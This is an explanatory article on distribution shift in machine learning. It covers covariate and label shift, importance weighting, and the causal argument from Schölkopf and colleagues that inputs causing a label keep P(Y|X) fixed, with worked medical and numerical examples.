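# Causal and anticausal prediction and the fixed-conditional assumption

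## Shifting inputs, fixed conditionals, and the direction of cause

In statistics and machine learning, covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a predictor have a different distribution in use than in training, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Many methods for adapting a predictor to new data assume that this relation stays fixed. According to one influential argument, whether that assumption holds depends largely on whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it.

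A predictor estimates a label, Y, from inputs, X, such as a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. People usually fit the predictor on one population, the source, and use it on another, the target, such as a second hospital or the same hospital a year later. A "domain" is any population, place or period that data come from. Labels tend to be plentiful in the source and scarce or absent in the target, which is why people reuse the source predictor instead of fitting a new one on the target.

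A model trained on source data can be relied on for target data only if something stays the same between the two. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. No one could detect this change from the new pictures alone. The usual solution is to assume that P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input, is the same in source and target, which is called the fixed-conditional assumption.

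### Two ways to write one distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

A joint distribution of inputs and labels can be split into how common each input is and the distribution of labels given that input, or into how common each label is and the distribution of inputs given that label. Both splits are valid for any joint distribution. Types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

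- **Covariate shift:** P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) is the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.)
- **Label shift:** P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) is the same. A disease becomes more common, but it produces the same symptoms as before.
- **Y|X shift:** P(Y|X) itself differs. Much of the literature calls this concept shift or concept drift.

Sampling alone can cause covariate shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that this happens when the chance of entering the dataset depends on X but not on Y, as when a study recruits mostly young volunteers.

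By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so a change in P(Y) ordinarily changes P(Y|X) too, and most label shifts are also Y|X shifts. D2L points out an exception, which is when the input fully determines the label. If a given picture can only be of a cat, it remains a picture of a cat however many cats there are. Several factors can also change at once, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that in healthcare they do so more often than not.

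### What reweighting can repair

If only P(X) has changed, there is a neat correction. Write Pₛ for source probabilities, Pₜ for target probabilities, and loss(x, y) for the penalty a predictor incurs on input x when the label is y. The target risk is the average penalty in the target:

target risk = Σ Pₜ(x) Pₜ(y|x) loss(x, y)

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Under the fixed-conditional assumption, Pₛ(y|x) can replace Pₜ(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by Pₛ(x) then gives

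target risk = Σ Pₛ(x) Pₛ(y|x) w(x) loss(x, y), with w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each example weighted by w(x). This method, called importance weighting, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, and it needs no target labels. D2L describes a common way to get the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and converting its output into the ratio.

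An invented example illustrates the identity. A diagnostic model errs on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In the source, 80% of patients are younger, so the overall error rate is 8%. In the target, the two groups are equal in size, so the error rate is 12.5%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a younger patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an older one. The weighted source average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 12.5%, which matches the target error rate.

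The conditional may change as well. If older patients in the target have a form of the illness that was absent from the source, and the model errs on 35% of them, the true target error is 20%. The weighted average is still 12.5%, because the only target information it uses is the patients' ages. In general, importance weighting gives the risk in an imaginary population that has the target's inputs and the source's conditional. Weights w(x) based on inputs alone cannot be used to detect that the real target is different. A model fitted with these weights is also suited to the imaginary population.

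Butler and colleagues open with a fictional case of this kind. A sepsis model works well at the hospital that built it and badly at another. The inputs have visibly shifted, so the investigators try importance weighting, but it helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the relation between readings and sepsis has changed. The investigators solve the problem by calibrating the instruments.

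The identity also requires overlap, meaning that any input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Where Pₜ(x) is positive and Pₛ(x) is zero, the weight would have to be infinite. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the source's P(Y|X) is arbitrary at inputs the source never contains, since any value fits the source distribution equally well. At those inputs, "the conditional is the same in both" therefore has no definite meaning. When overlap is thin, a few source cases with very large weights can dominate the average and make it erratic, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) note in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. One common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the average more stable but corrects less fully for the shift.

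### Arrows, causes and effects

P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) come from two equally valid factorisations of the joint distribution, so probability theory alone does not explain why one should stay fixed and the other should not. Causal knowledge gives a reason to expect one of them to stay fixed.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that if someone could force people to smoke more or less, and hold everything else constant, the rate of lung cancer would change. Butler and colleagues use an example that also includes weight loss, which can be simplified to the chain smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. Because this chain has no direct arrow from smoking to weight loss, it implies that among people with the same cancer status, smoking history gives no further information about weight loss. In general, once the direct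 causes of a variable are known, the variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it.

Two other arrangements of three variables are common. In the first, one variable influences two others, which are correlated although neither affects the other. The shared influence is called a hidden common cause when it is missing from the data. Age or exposure to hazards at work could be a hidden common cause of smoking and lung cancer if nobody recorded it. In the second arrangement, two variables influence a third, and selecting cases by the third can create a correlation between the first two where none existed. If a clinic admits people who have either of two unrelated illnesses, its patients who lack one are more likely to have the other.

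Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, sorted prediction problems by the direction of the arrow between X and Y. In causal prediction the inputs cause the label. Estimating someone's risk of lung cancer from smoking history is an example, and doctors have many tools for it. Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors*, compared twelve, which draw on predictors such as years of smoking, cigarettes per day and years since quitting. (Real tools are seldom pure cases. Two of the twelve also ask about a cough, which may be an early effect of the cancer.)

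In anticausal prediction the label causes the inputs, as when a doctor diagnoses influenza from the fever it produces. Miljković, Patić and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype*, followed outpatients in Novi Sad, Serbia, over two winters. In 2022/23, 12.2% of the patients tested positive for influenza, as did 34.93% of those with a fever. The next winter only 3.8% tested positive, and no symptom, including fever, indicated more than a 9.17% chance of influenza. A rule learned in the first winter would have badly overstated the risk in the second. The accuracy of fever as a sign of influenza also dropped from 0.785 to 0.634, which is too far for rarer influenza alone to explain. These figures imply that fever had become more common among patients without influenza, so the change between winters was not a pure label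 shift.

A variable's mechanism is the process that produces it from its direct causes, and P(effect | causes) describes that process. When predicting lung cancer from smoking, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which is also what the predictor estimates. When predicting influenza from fever, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) depends on both the mechanism and the prevalence of influenza. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanisms are independent: a mechanism carries no information about the distribution of its inputs, so one can change without the other. Under this assumption, covariate shift is the natural expectation in causal prediction, and label shift is the natural expectation in anticausal prediction.

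Researchers do not always follow this advice. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. This example assumes a fixed conditional in an anticausal problem. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the reason to doubt that assumption in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise substantially, even though pneumonia makes people cough just as it did before.

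### A fixed conditional is not a fixed error

If P(Y|X) is fixed, a given model has the same expected loss at each particular input, but its average loss can still change because it depends on how often each input occurs. Schölkopf and colleagues warn against assuming that a model will work as well as before because P(Y|X) has not changed. In the example of the two age groups, the error rate rose from 8% to 12.5% with no change in P(Y|X), only because the target had more of the patients on whom the model does poorly.

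A shift in inputs also causes problems when the model is too simple to match the true relationship. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and an ordinary fit concentrates them where training inputs were rare. Suppose that Y is exactly the square of X, that X can be 0, 1 or 2, and that the model is a straight line. These values have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in the source, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in the target. The best line for the source is roughly Y = 1.63X − 0.21. Its mean squared error is 0.19 in the source and 0.49 in the target. The error more than doubles even though the conditional is the same in both populations and has no noise.

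Importance weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5 on the three values move the fit to about Y = 2.37X − 0.95 and reduce the target error to 0.19, the lowest a straight line can reach on the target. A model that allowed for a curve would have needed no weights, since it could be right everywhere. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) trace the general result for models with a fixed set of parameters to work by Shimodaira in 2000. They extend it to kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible method. If the method can't represent the true function, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source inputs, which may be a poor one for the target.

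Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, when the model can represent the truth, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood on source data is optimal in the worst case up to a constant factor. The shift can still increase target error. Their bound on the excess target error is proportional to Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of source examples and Iₛ and Iₜ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target populations, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the model's parameters. The bound is large when target predictions depend on parameters that the source data barely constrain, and it shrinks as the number of source examples grows.

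A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a Y|X shift. Feng and colleagues ran their twelve lung cancer tools on a cohort from Guangzhou, in southern China. Among people who had ever smoked, every tool predicted too few cancers, between 57% and 79% of the number that occurred. Smokers with the same recorded history may face a higher risk in Guangzhou because of causes the tools leave out, or the formulas may fit badly for the kinds of smoker common there. The ratio of predicted to observed cases is consistent with both explanations. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that the conditional is fixed either, because an easier mix of cases can mask a change in it.

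Anyone who relies on the fixed-conditional assumption therefore has to explain, in causal terms, why P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. A second question is how to check that it has. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, treat covariate shift as a hypothesis that labelled samples from both populations can refute, but in most applications the target labels are missing. The last question is empirical, and asks how often the conditional had stayed the same when researchers had the labels and checked.

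## Why a mechanism should not change when its inputs do

The causal argument for a fixed conditional starts from a very small model. Schölkopf and colleagues take one cause, C, and one effect, E, and write

E = φ(C, N)

The function φ is the same for every case. N, the noise, stands for everything else that influences the effect. If C is how much a person smokes and E is whether they develop lung cancer, N covers genes, air pollution, diet and luck. N must be statistically independent of C, which rules out a hidden common cause, since smokers would then differ from non-smokers in N as well as in C. Under this condition,

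P(E = e | C = c) = P(φ(c, N) = e)

The right-hand side contains the function and the distribution of the noise, but not P(C). The same conditional can therefore go with any distribution of causes and can stay fixed when that distribution shifts, although nothing so far implies that it will.

To argue that a mechanism stays the same when its inputs change, Schölkopf and colleagues need the independence of mechanisms. If P(C) and P(E|C) contain no information about each other, a change in one is no reason to believe that the other has changed. In causal prediction, where the cause C is the input and the effect E is the label, they conclude from a shift in P(X) alone that P(Y|X) is the same in both populations. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011), a working-paper version of the argument, lists the additional assumptions for this step as "none".

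The paper's example is gene splicing. A cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out some stretches and joins the rest, and biologists try to predict from the DNA sequence where the cuts will be. The sequence is the cause and the cut is the effect. Genomes differ statistically from species to species, but the machinery that does the cutting, the spliceosome, may have changed little over evolution. (The paper names the ribosome, which has a different function.) A model of splicing learned from one species might therefore work on another, and researchers could pool data from several species to learn the mechanism better.

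If mechanisms and inputs change independently, a shift in the inputs gives no information about whether the mechanism has changed, so the mechanism may still differ. Suppose that it differs between three in ten pairs of hospitals. Under independence, it also differs in three in ten of the pairs whose patients differ. Concluding that P(Y|X) is the same therefore requires a further assumption, that mechanisms seldom change. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses a premise of this kind, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a change in the set-up of an experiment often alters only a few of the mechanisms involved. On this hypothesis, if a change in P(X) already accounts for the difference between two populations, a further change in P(Y|X) is less likely.

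Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no theorems, and *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes independent mechanisms as an informal principle with several possible formal versions. The fixed conditional is best treated as a default assumption, reasonable until there is a specific reason to suspect that the mechanism differs.

### Autonomy, exogeneity and shared information

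Economists had a version of this idea long before machine learning researchers did. In 1938 Ragnar Frisch introduced the term "autonomy". A discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explained that a feature is autonomous if it remains invariant when other things change. The discussant credited Tjalling Koopmans with a related sense, in which a relation is autonomous if one can move it from one model to another.

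Trygve Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and illustrated it in the 1940s with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and the car's top speed. That relation would have little autonomy because it would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy, the range of changes under which a relation would still hold, from persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur.

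The car example is a warning about the later argument, because it shows that a relation can run from cause to effect without being very autonomous. Pressing the throttle makes the car go faster, so predicting speed from throttle pressure is causal prediction, but the conditional still breaks down when the engine wears out or the road goes uphill.

Economists also call a cause exogenous when P(effect | cause) stays the same even if the process that generates the cause changes. Schölkopf and colleagues note that their independence assumption is closely related to this idea. Within machine learning, they credit Amos Storkey, who wrote the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), with describing covariate shift in causal prediction and label shift in anticausal prediction before they did. Storkey also described cases where both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism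 change.

What it means for a mechanism to contain "no information" about its inputs is still vague. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, made it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Two objects are algorithmically independent when the shortest description of both together is no shorter than their separate shortest descriptions combined. If X causes Y and nothing else links them, Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that

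K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

up to a constant. Describing the causes and describing the mechanism are then two separate jobs, and finishing one saves no work on the other.

Their main example has a two-valued cause that shifts the average of a normally distributed effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has two settings, used equally often, and fills bags to an average of 490 grams on one setting and 510 on the other, with a standard deviation of 5 grams on each. In the causal direction, the settings are trivial to describe, and the mechanism needs three numbers: a midpoint of 500, a shift of 10 either way and a standard deviation of 5.

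In the other direction, one first describes the distribution of weights, which has two humps and is described by the same three numbers, and then how to guess the setting from the weight. The probability of the higher setting at weight y is ½(1 + tanh(0.4(y − 500))), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at 500 grams. Its midpoint is the same 500, and its steepness, 0.4, is 10 divided by 5 squared. P(weight) and P(setting | weight) therefore share information. If the weight caused the setting, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the curve to line up so exactly with the dip between the humps.

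Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns them into values of Y. If the designs of the source and the machine share information, something other than the values passed between them must connect the two, such as an engineer who built both. Janzing and Schölkopf state that they assume the independence of mechanisms as a first principle rather than deriving it. The postulate is formulated in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, so applying it to data requires a substitute for that measure.

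A further gap, more important for prediction, is that algorithmic independence is a property of one population at one time, whereas the fixed-conditional assumption compares two populations. *Phenomenological Causality* comes closer to that comparison because it deals with which changes are easy to make. Its example is a ball that rolls down a slope and then passes light barriers on a level track. The starting position is the cause and the speed at the barriers is the effect. It is easy to change the distribution of starting positions by releasing the ball from somewhere else, and this leaves the relation between position and speed unchanged. Changing the distribution of speeds while keeping P(position | speed) fixed could take many coordinated adjustments. On this view, causal conditionals tend to stay fixed because ordinary disturbances to a system act on one mechanism at a time.

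### What would defeat the presumption

If E = φ(C, N), then P(E|C) depends on the distribution of the noise N as well as on the function φ, and this is the weakest point in the argument. A law of nature may fix φ everywhere, but the distribution of N can differ between populations. Schölkopf and colleagues recognise this, and treat the case where φ stays the same and the noise changes as a separate problem. Their remark that the assumption is plausible for "a mechanism of nature" gives little support for a fixed P(Y|X) when much of what determines the label is in N.

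When inputs are recorded too coarsely, the conditional can change even though the mechanism does not. Suppose a dataset records only whether people smoke, and the risk of some disease is 10% for smokers of strong cigarettes and 2% for smokers of light ones. In the source, three quarters of smokers choose the strong kind, so the risk among smokers is 8%. In the target, only a quarter do, so the risk is 4%. P(disease | smoker) has halved, although each kind of cigarette is as harmful as before. The true cause is the dose of smoke, which the dataset does not record. If it recorded the kind of cigarette, the conditional would be the same in the source and the target.

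People also adjust mechanisms to suit the inputs. A hospital whose patients are getting older may open a geriatric ward, in which case the shift in ages lowers the risk of death at a given age. They can also choose inputs to suit the mechanism. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) treats a question as the cause of its answer, and notes that someone who knows the respondent, as in a classroom, may tailor the question to them. It adds that some mechanisms may have evolved together. Even splicing is open to this objection, since the machinery and the genome it works on evolve in the same organisms.

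A single event can change both the causes and the mechanism. A recession changes who applies for a loan and how likely a given applicant is to repay it. Storkey's cases include datasets that correspond to different values of a common cause of C and E, and datasets assembled by selecting on a consequence of E, as when hospital records cover only people ill enough to be admitted.

Such complications are very common in data about people and much rarer in data about rolling balls. Jin and colleagues observe that researchers have traditionally applied the principle to physical processes and not to social or linguistic ones. The presumption that the mechanism stays fixed is strong when the mechanism is physical and the inputs record most of what affects the outcome. It is weak for a model that predicts income from census answers, even if every input is a cause of the label.

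### Unlabelled data as indirect evidence

If P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), more unlabelled inputs should not help estimate P(Y|X). This makes the principle testable in semi-supervised learning, where researchers train a predictor on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Schölkopf and colleagues predicted that the unlabelled examples would be useless in causal prediction but could help in anticausal prediction.

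With the filling machine, for example, a histogram of enough bag weights shows two humps with a dip at 500 grams, and a few bags with known settings are enough to tell which hump belongs to which setting. But a long log of settings without weights does not help predict the weight from the setting.

Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, derived the causal half of the prediction from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the parameters of the cause's distribution and ψ those of the mechanism. If prior beliefs about them are independent, so that p(θ, ψ) = p(θ) p(ψ), then the beliefs after seeing the data are

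p(θ | all observed causes) × p(ψ | labelled pairs)

If θ and ψ are independent in the prior, unlabelled causes sharpen the estimate of θ without changing the estimate of ψ. Geiger and Kern also consider a prior in which θ and ψ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.75. Unlimited unlabelled causes then reveal that θ is 1, and the expected value of ψ rises from 0 to 0.75, although no effects have been observed. This change comes entirely from the prior. The derivation therefore shows what follows from assuming independent mechanisms, but it cannot justify that assumption.

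To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues re-analysed other researchers' published results. They classed a dataset as causal if its inputs cause the label, and as "anticausal or confounded" if any input was an effect of the label or shared a hidden common cause with it. In a benchmark of eight datasets, semi-supervised methods helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. They gave no significant improvement on the only causal one, where the task is to predict a protein's local structure from its amino acids. Schölkopf and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from so few datasets.

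A larger comparison tested six classifiers on 26 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. It used self-training, a semi-supervised method in which a classifier labels some of the unlabelled examples itself and then learns from them. According to the paper's supplementary material, 13 datasets were anticausal or confounded, three were causal and ten were unclear. Self-training reduced errors on several of the 13 but did not significantly reduce them on the three causal datasets. Those three are an odd sample of causal prediction because two of them involve unusually dependable mechanisms. One is about which way a balance tips, which follows the laws of levers, and another is about whether White can win a chess endgame, which follows the rules of chess. The third is about splice sites.

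The only p-values come from 31 regression datasets, where the label is a number. Seven were anticausal, nine causal and 15 unclear. Semi-supervised regression had a lower error than ordinary regression on all seven anticausal datasets. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the gains with the losses, gave a p-value of 0.0156 for these seven datasets and 0.6523 for the nine causal ones.

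This meta-analysis is weak evidence for the prediction, although *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites it as corroboration. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can produce (2/2⁷), and improvements on all seven would produce it, however small they were. Nine datasets are too few for a null result to be strong evidence of no effect. Schölkopf and colleagues also tested each group against zero but reported no test of the difference between the groups, which is what the hypothesis is about.

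With so few datasets, the sorting matters a great deal. Schölkopf and colleagues did it before the regression analysis, which guards against choosing categories to fit the results, but they acknowledge in the supplement that it was subjective. They list one heart-disease dataset as unclear among the classification problems and as anticausal among the regression problems. Some of their other decisions are doubtful. They count a pollution dataset as anticausal on the ground that a city's mortality rate affects how many of its residents are over 65. In another dataset, the label is birth weight, and the input it supposedly causes is an indicator of low birth weight, which is just a cruder measure of the same thing. If both datasets were moved to the unclear group, five improvements out of five would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the paper's 5% threshold.

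Even a perfect result would support the fixed-conditional assumption only indirectly. It would show that P(X) is uninformative about P(Y|X) within one population, but the mechanism could still differ in another. Small gains from unlabelled inputs in causal prediction would not refute the principle either, because such inputs can improve a model that is too simple, like the straight line fitted to a curve, even when P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X).

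### Later refinements and tests

*On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) proves the claim formally for models with known parametric forms. The learner has m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target examples, and its excess risk is its target loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. In anticausal prediction, the unlabelled examples matter most, and the excess risk typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In causal prediction, they don't help, and the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/m only if P(Y|X) is the same in source and target. Because the theorem assumes that P(Y|X) is fixed, it gives no further reason to believe that it is.

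Real problems often mix the two directions. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, notes that people may not know whether an input is a cause or an effect, though in medicine it can be fairly easy to tell the causes of an illness from its symptoms. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) worked out how unlabelled data can help when a model uses both risk factors and symptoms. The useful information is in P(symptoms | risk factors). Among people with the same risk factors, the symptoms may fall into two clusters, one for the ill and one for the healthy. The distribution of the risk factors is still uninformative, as expected from the original argument. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to more complicated causal graphs in *Semi-Supervised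 Learning under General Causal Models*. They use unlabelled data to help fit a model of the whole graph, then train a predictor on synthetic labelled examples that the model generates.

The largest later test of the original claim used language tasks. Jin and colleagues classified a task as causal when annotators produced the label from the input, as in summarising an article, and as anticausal when the label came first, as when a customer's opinion led them to write a review. They collected 105 published comparisons of semi-supervised with ordinary training. Semi-supervised training improved results by an average of 0.04 points in the 55 causal comparisons and 1.70 points in the 50 anticausal ones. Unlike the 2012 analysis, they tested the difference between the groups directly, and the p-value was 0.011.

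This is better evidence than seven regression datasets. However, the causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabelled data made a considerable difference in some causal tasks even though the average effect was close to zero. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and uneven amounts of research across tasks may have exaggerated the contrast.

They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They enciphered English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, then added random errors to whichever version they wanted to be the effect. Unlabelled data raised translation scores by about 38 points in the anticausal direction and by 2 to 4 points in the causal one. Some of that gap may come from their method, which trains a model to restore corrupted text, because recovering a clean cause from a corrupted effect is the same kind of task.

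Jin and colleagues checked independent mechanisms more directly by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with the number of bits that trained language models needed to compress a set of translations. They compared the causal order, which describes the original text and then the translation, with the reverse order. The causal order took fewer bits in five of six datasets. For English sentences translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, while the reverse order took 2,427. If neither order had an advantage, the causal order would still take fewer bits in at least five of six datasets about one time in nine.

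Jin and colleagues also compared causal and anticausal tasks under a change of population. Across 33 published results, adapting a model to a new domain with a small number of target labels improved it by 5.18 points on causal tasks and 1.26 points on anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They take this as evidence for independent mechanisms, because adaptation should be easier when the mechanism stays the same. But they measured the improvement against a source model used without adaptation. If P(Y|X) had changed more in the causal tasks, that model would have done worse on the target and left more errors for the new labels to correct, so a shift in P(Y|X) would also produce a larger gain.

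## Why the conditional changes when causes are predicted from effects

In anticausal prediction, label shift is the natural expectation: P(Y) changes while the mechanism, P(X|Y), stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, this usually changes P(Y|X). It usually changes the distribution of the inputs too, because

P(x) = Σ P(x|y) P(y), summed over all labels y

A change in P(Y) therefore generally alters both P(X) and P(Y|X). Someone with only unlabelled target data can see the change in P(X) but not the change in P(Y|X), so they may treat the problem as covariate shift and use importance weighting, which assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in the source and target.

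### A diagnostic test at two prevalences

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, so nine in ten ill people test positive, and a specificity of 95%, so 19 in 20 healthy people test negative. The disease causes the result, and these two percentages describe P(X|Y) completely. The disease affects 1% of people in the source population and 20% in the target population. The table gives the results for 10,000 people in each population, and for the source after importance weighting.

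| | Source | Target | Source weighted by test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 90 | 1,800 | 338 |
| Healthy, test positive | 495 | 400 | 1,862 |
| Ill, test negative | 10 | 200 | 8 |
| Healthy, test negative | 9,405 | 7,600 | 7,792 |
| Chance of illness after a positive test | 15.4% | 81.8% | 15.4% |

In the source, 5.85% of people test positive, and most of them are healthy, because the test's small error rate among 9,900 healthy people produces more positives than 100 ill people can. In the target, 22% test positive, and most of them are ill. A doctor who treats anyone more likely than not to have the disease should therefore treat on the basis of a single positive test in the target but not in the source, although the test works the same way in both.

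Importance weighting multiplies each positive test by 0.22/0.0585 = 3.76 and each negative test by 0.78/0.9415 = 0.83, which gives the weighted source the right share of positive tests. But an ill person and a healthy person with the same result get the same weight, so the mix of ill and healthy people among the positives doesn't change. The estimate therefore remains 15.4%, which is wrong, and a larger source sample would make it more precise without correcting it.

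The prevalence in the weighted population is also far too low, at 3.5% instead of 20%. Lipton and colleagues describe a practical example of this problem, in which a hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January the detector labels 5% of patients positive. They suspect that the true rate is higher than 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

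Diagnostic testing shows the same asymmetry. A test's positive predictive value is the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that this value rises with prevalence, while sensitivity and specificity are considered stable properties of the test. Applying the fixed-conditional assumption to a diagnostic test therefore means assuming that its predictive values are the same everywhere.

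### A straight line that bends when reversed

The same thing happens with continuous variables. Schölkopf and colleagues use the model X = Y + N, where the cause Y and the noise N are independent and uniformly distributed. Suppose Y is the temperature of a cold store, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 degrees, and X is the reading of a thermometer whose error is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1 degree.

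Predicting the reading from the temperature is easy. The errors average zero, so E(X|Y) = Y, a straight line that stays the same whatever temperatures the store happens to have. The reverse prediction is more complicated:

- for readings from −1 to 1, E(Y|X = x) = (x + 1)/2
- for readings from 1 to 3, E(Y|X = x) = x
- for readings from 3 to 5, E(Y|X = x) = (x + 3)/2

The line bends twice because the limits on the temperature rule out some errors. A reading of 4.5 could come from any temperature between 3.5 and 5.5, but the store never gets warmer than 4, so the temperature must be between 3.5 and 4, and the best estimate is 3.75. In another store, where temperatures range evenly from 0 to 10, the best estimate from the same reading and thermometer would be 4.5, so the bends reflect P(Y) in the source.

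They appear only when Y and N have ranges of different widths. If the temperature varied only from 0 to 2 degrees, a range as wide as the error's, E(Y|X) would be the straight line (x + 1)/2. That line would still be wrong for the store where the temperature ranges from 0 to 10, so a straight line is not evidence that the conditional would stay the same if P(Y) changed.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

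If P(X|Y) is fixed, a source predictor can be repaired without retraining. Dividing Pₛ(y|x) by Pₛ(y) leaves something proportional to P(x|y), and multiplying by Pₜ(y) puts in the target's prevalence:

Pₜ(y|x) ∝ Pₛ(y|x) Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y)

The results for all labels then need rescaling to add up to 1. For a positive test, the results are 0.154 × 0.20/0.01 = 3.08 for illness and 0.846 × 0.80/0.99 = 0.68 for health. The probability of illness is therefore 3.08/(3.08 + 0.68) = 81.8%, the correct figure for the target.

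Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and then applying Bayes' rule. Modelling P(X|Y) is hard when X is an image with millions of pixels, but the correction makes it unnecessary. *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) points out that an ordinary predictor of Y from X already contains the likelihood P(x|y) up to a constant factor, so the only new information needed is the ratio of target to source prevalence for each label.

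The same ratios can also be used as weights for retraining. In the test example, each ill person in the source gets a weight of 20 and each healthy person a weight of 0.81, which makes the source column of the table match the target column exactly. The source must contain examples of every label that occurs in the target, because reweighting can't add examples of a missing label.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates out the part of the correction that does not depend on prevalence. For a positive test, this part is P(positive | ill) / [P(positive | ill) + P(positive | healthy)] = 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. It equals the chance that someone who tests positive is ill when half the population is ill. Research data often have this balance because investigators recruit similar numbers of patients and healthy controls, or rebalance the data to help a model learn a rare class.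 According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, these practices cause label shift even more often than real changes in prevalence do. A model fitted to balanced data would put the chance of illness after a positive test at 94.7%, which is about six times too high when the prevalence is 1%.

The correction requires an accurate target prevalence and calibrated source probabilities. If the target's prevalence were taken to be 10%, the corrected probability would be 66.7% instead of 81.8%. The share of positive tests in the target can help to estimate the prevalence, as long as sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The source probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% are ill. Had the source model reported 30% for a positive test instead of 15.4%, the corrected figure would be 91%. *Maximum Likelihood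 with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore recommends calibrating the model on held-out source data before adapting it to a new prevalence.

A single overall prevalence may not be enough either. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, consider a model that finds mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site's training notes were chosen because they were likely to contain such mentions, but in deployment the site sends ordinary notes. A characteristic acronym can reveal which site a note came from, so the model may learn to associate that site's writing style with substance abuse and overestimate substance abuse in its ordinary notes.

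Even if P(X|Y) is fixed within each site, it changes in the pooled data because fewer of the notes that mention substance abuse now come from the first site. The correction would have to use a separate prevalence for each site. P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) are easy to confuse, and a table in the paper lists P(Y|X) as the distribution that stays the same under label shift, when it should be P(X|Y).

### When the conditional stays fixed anyway

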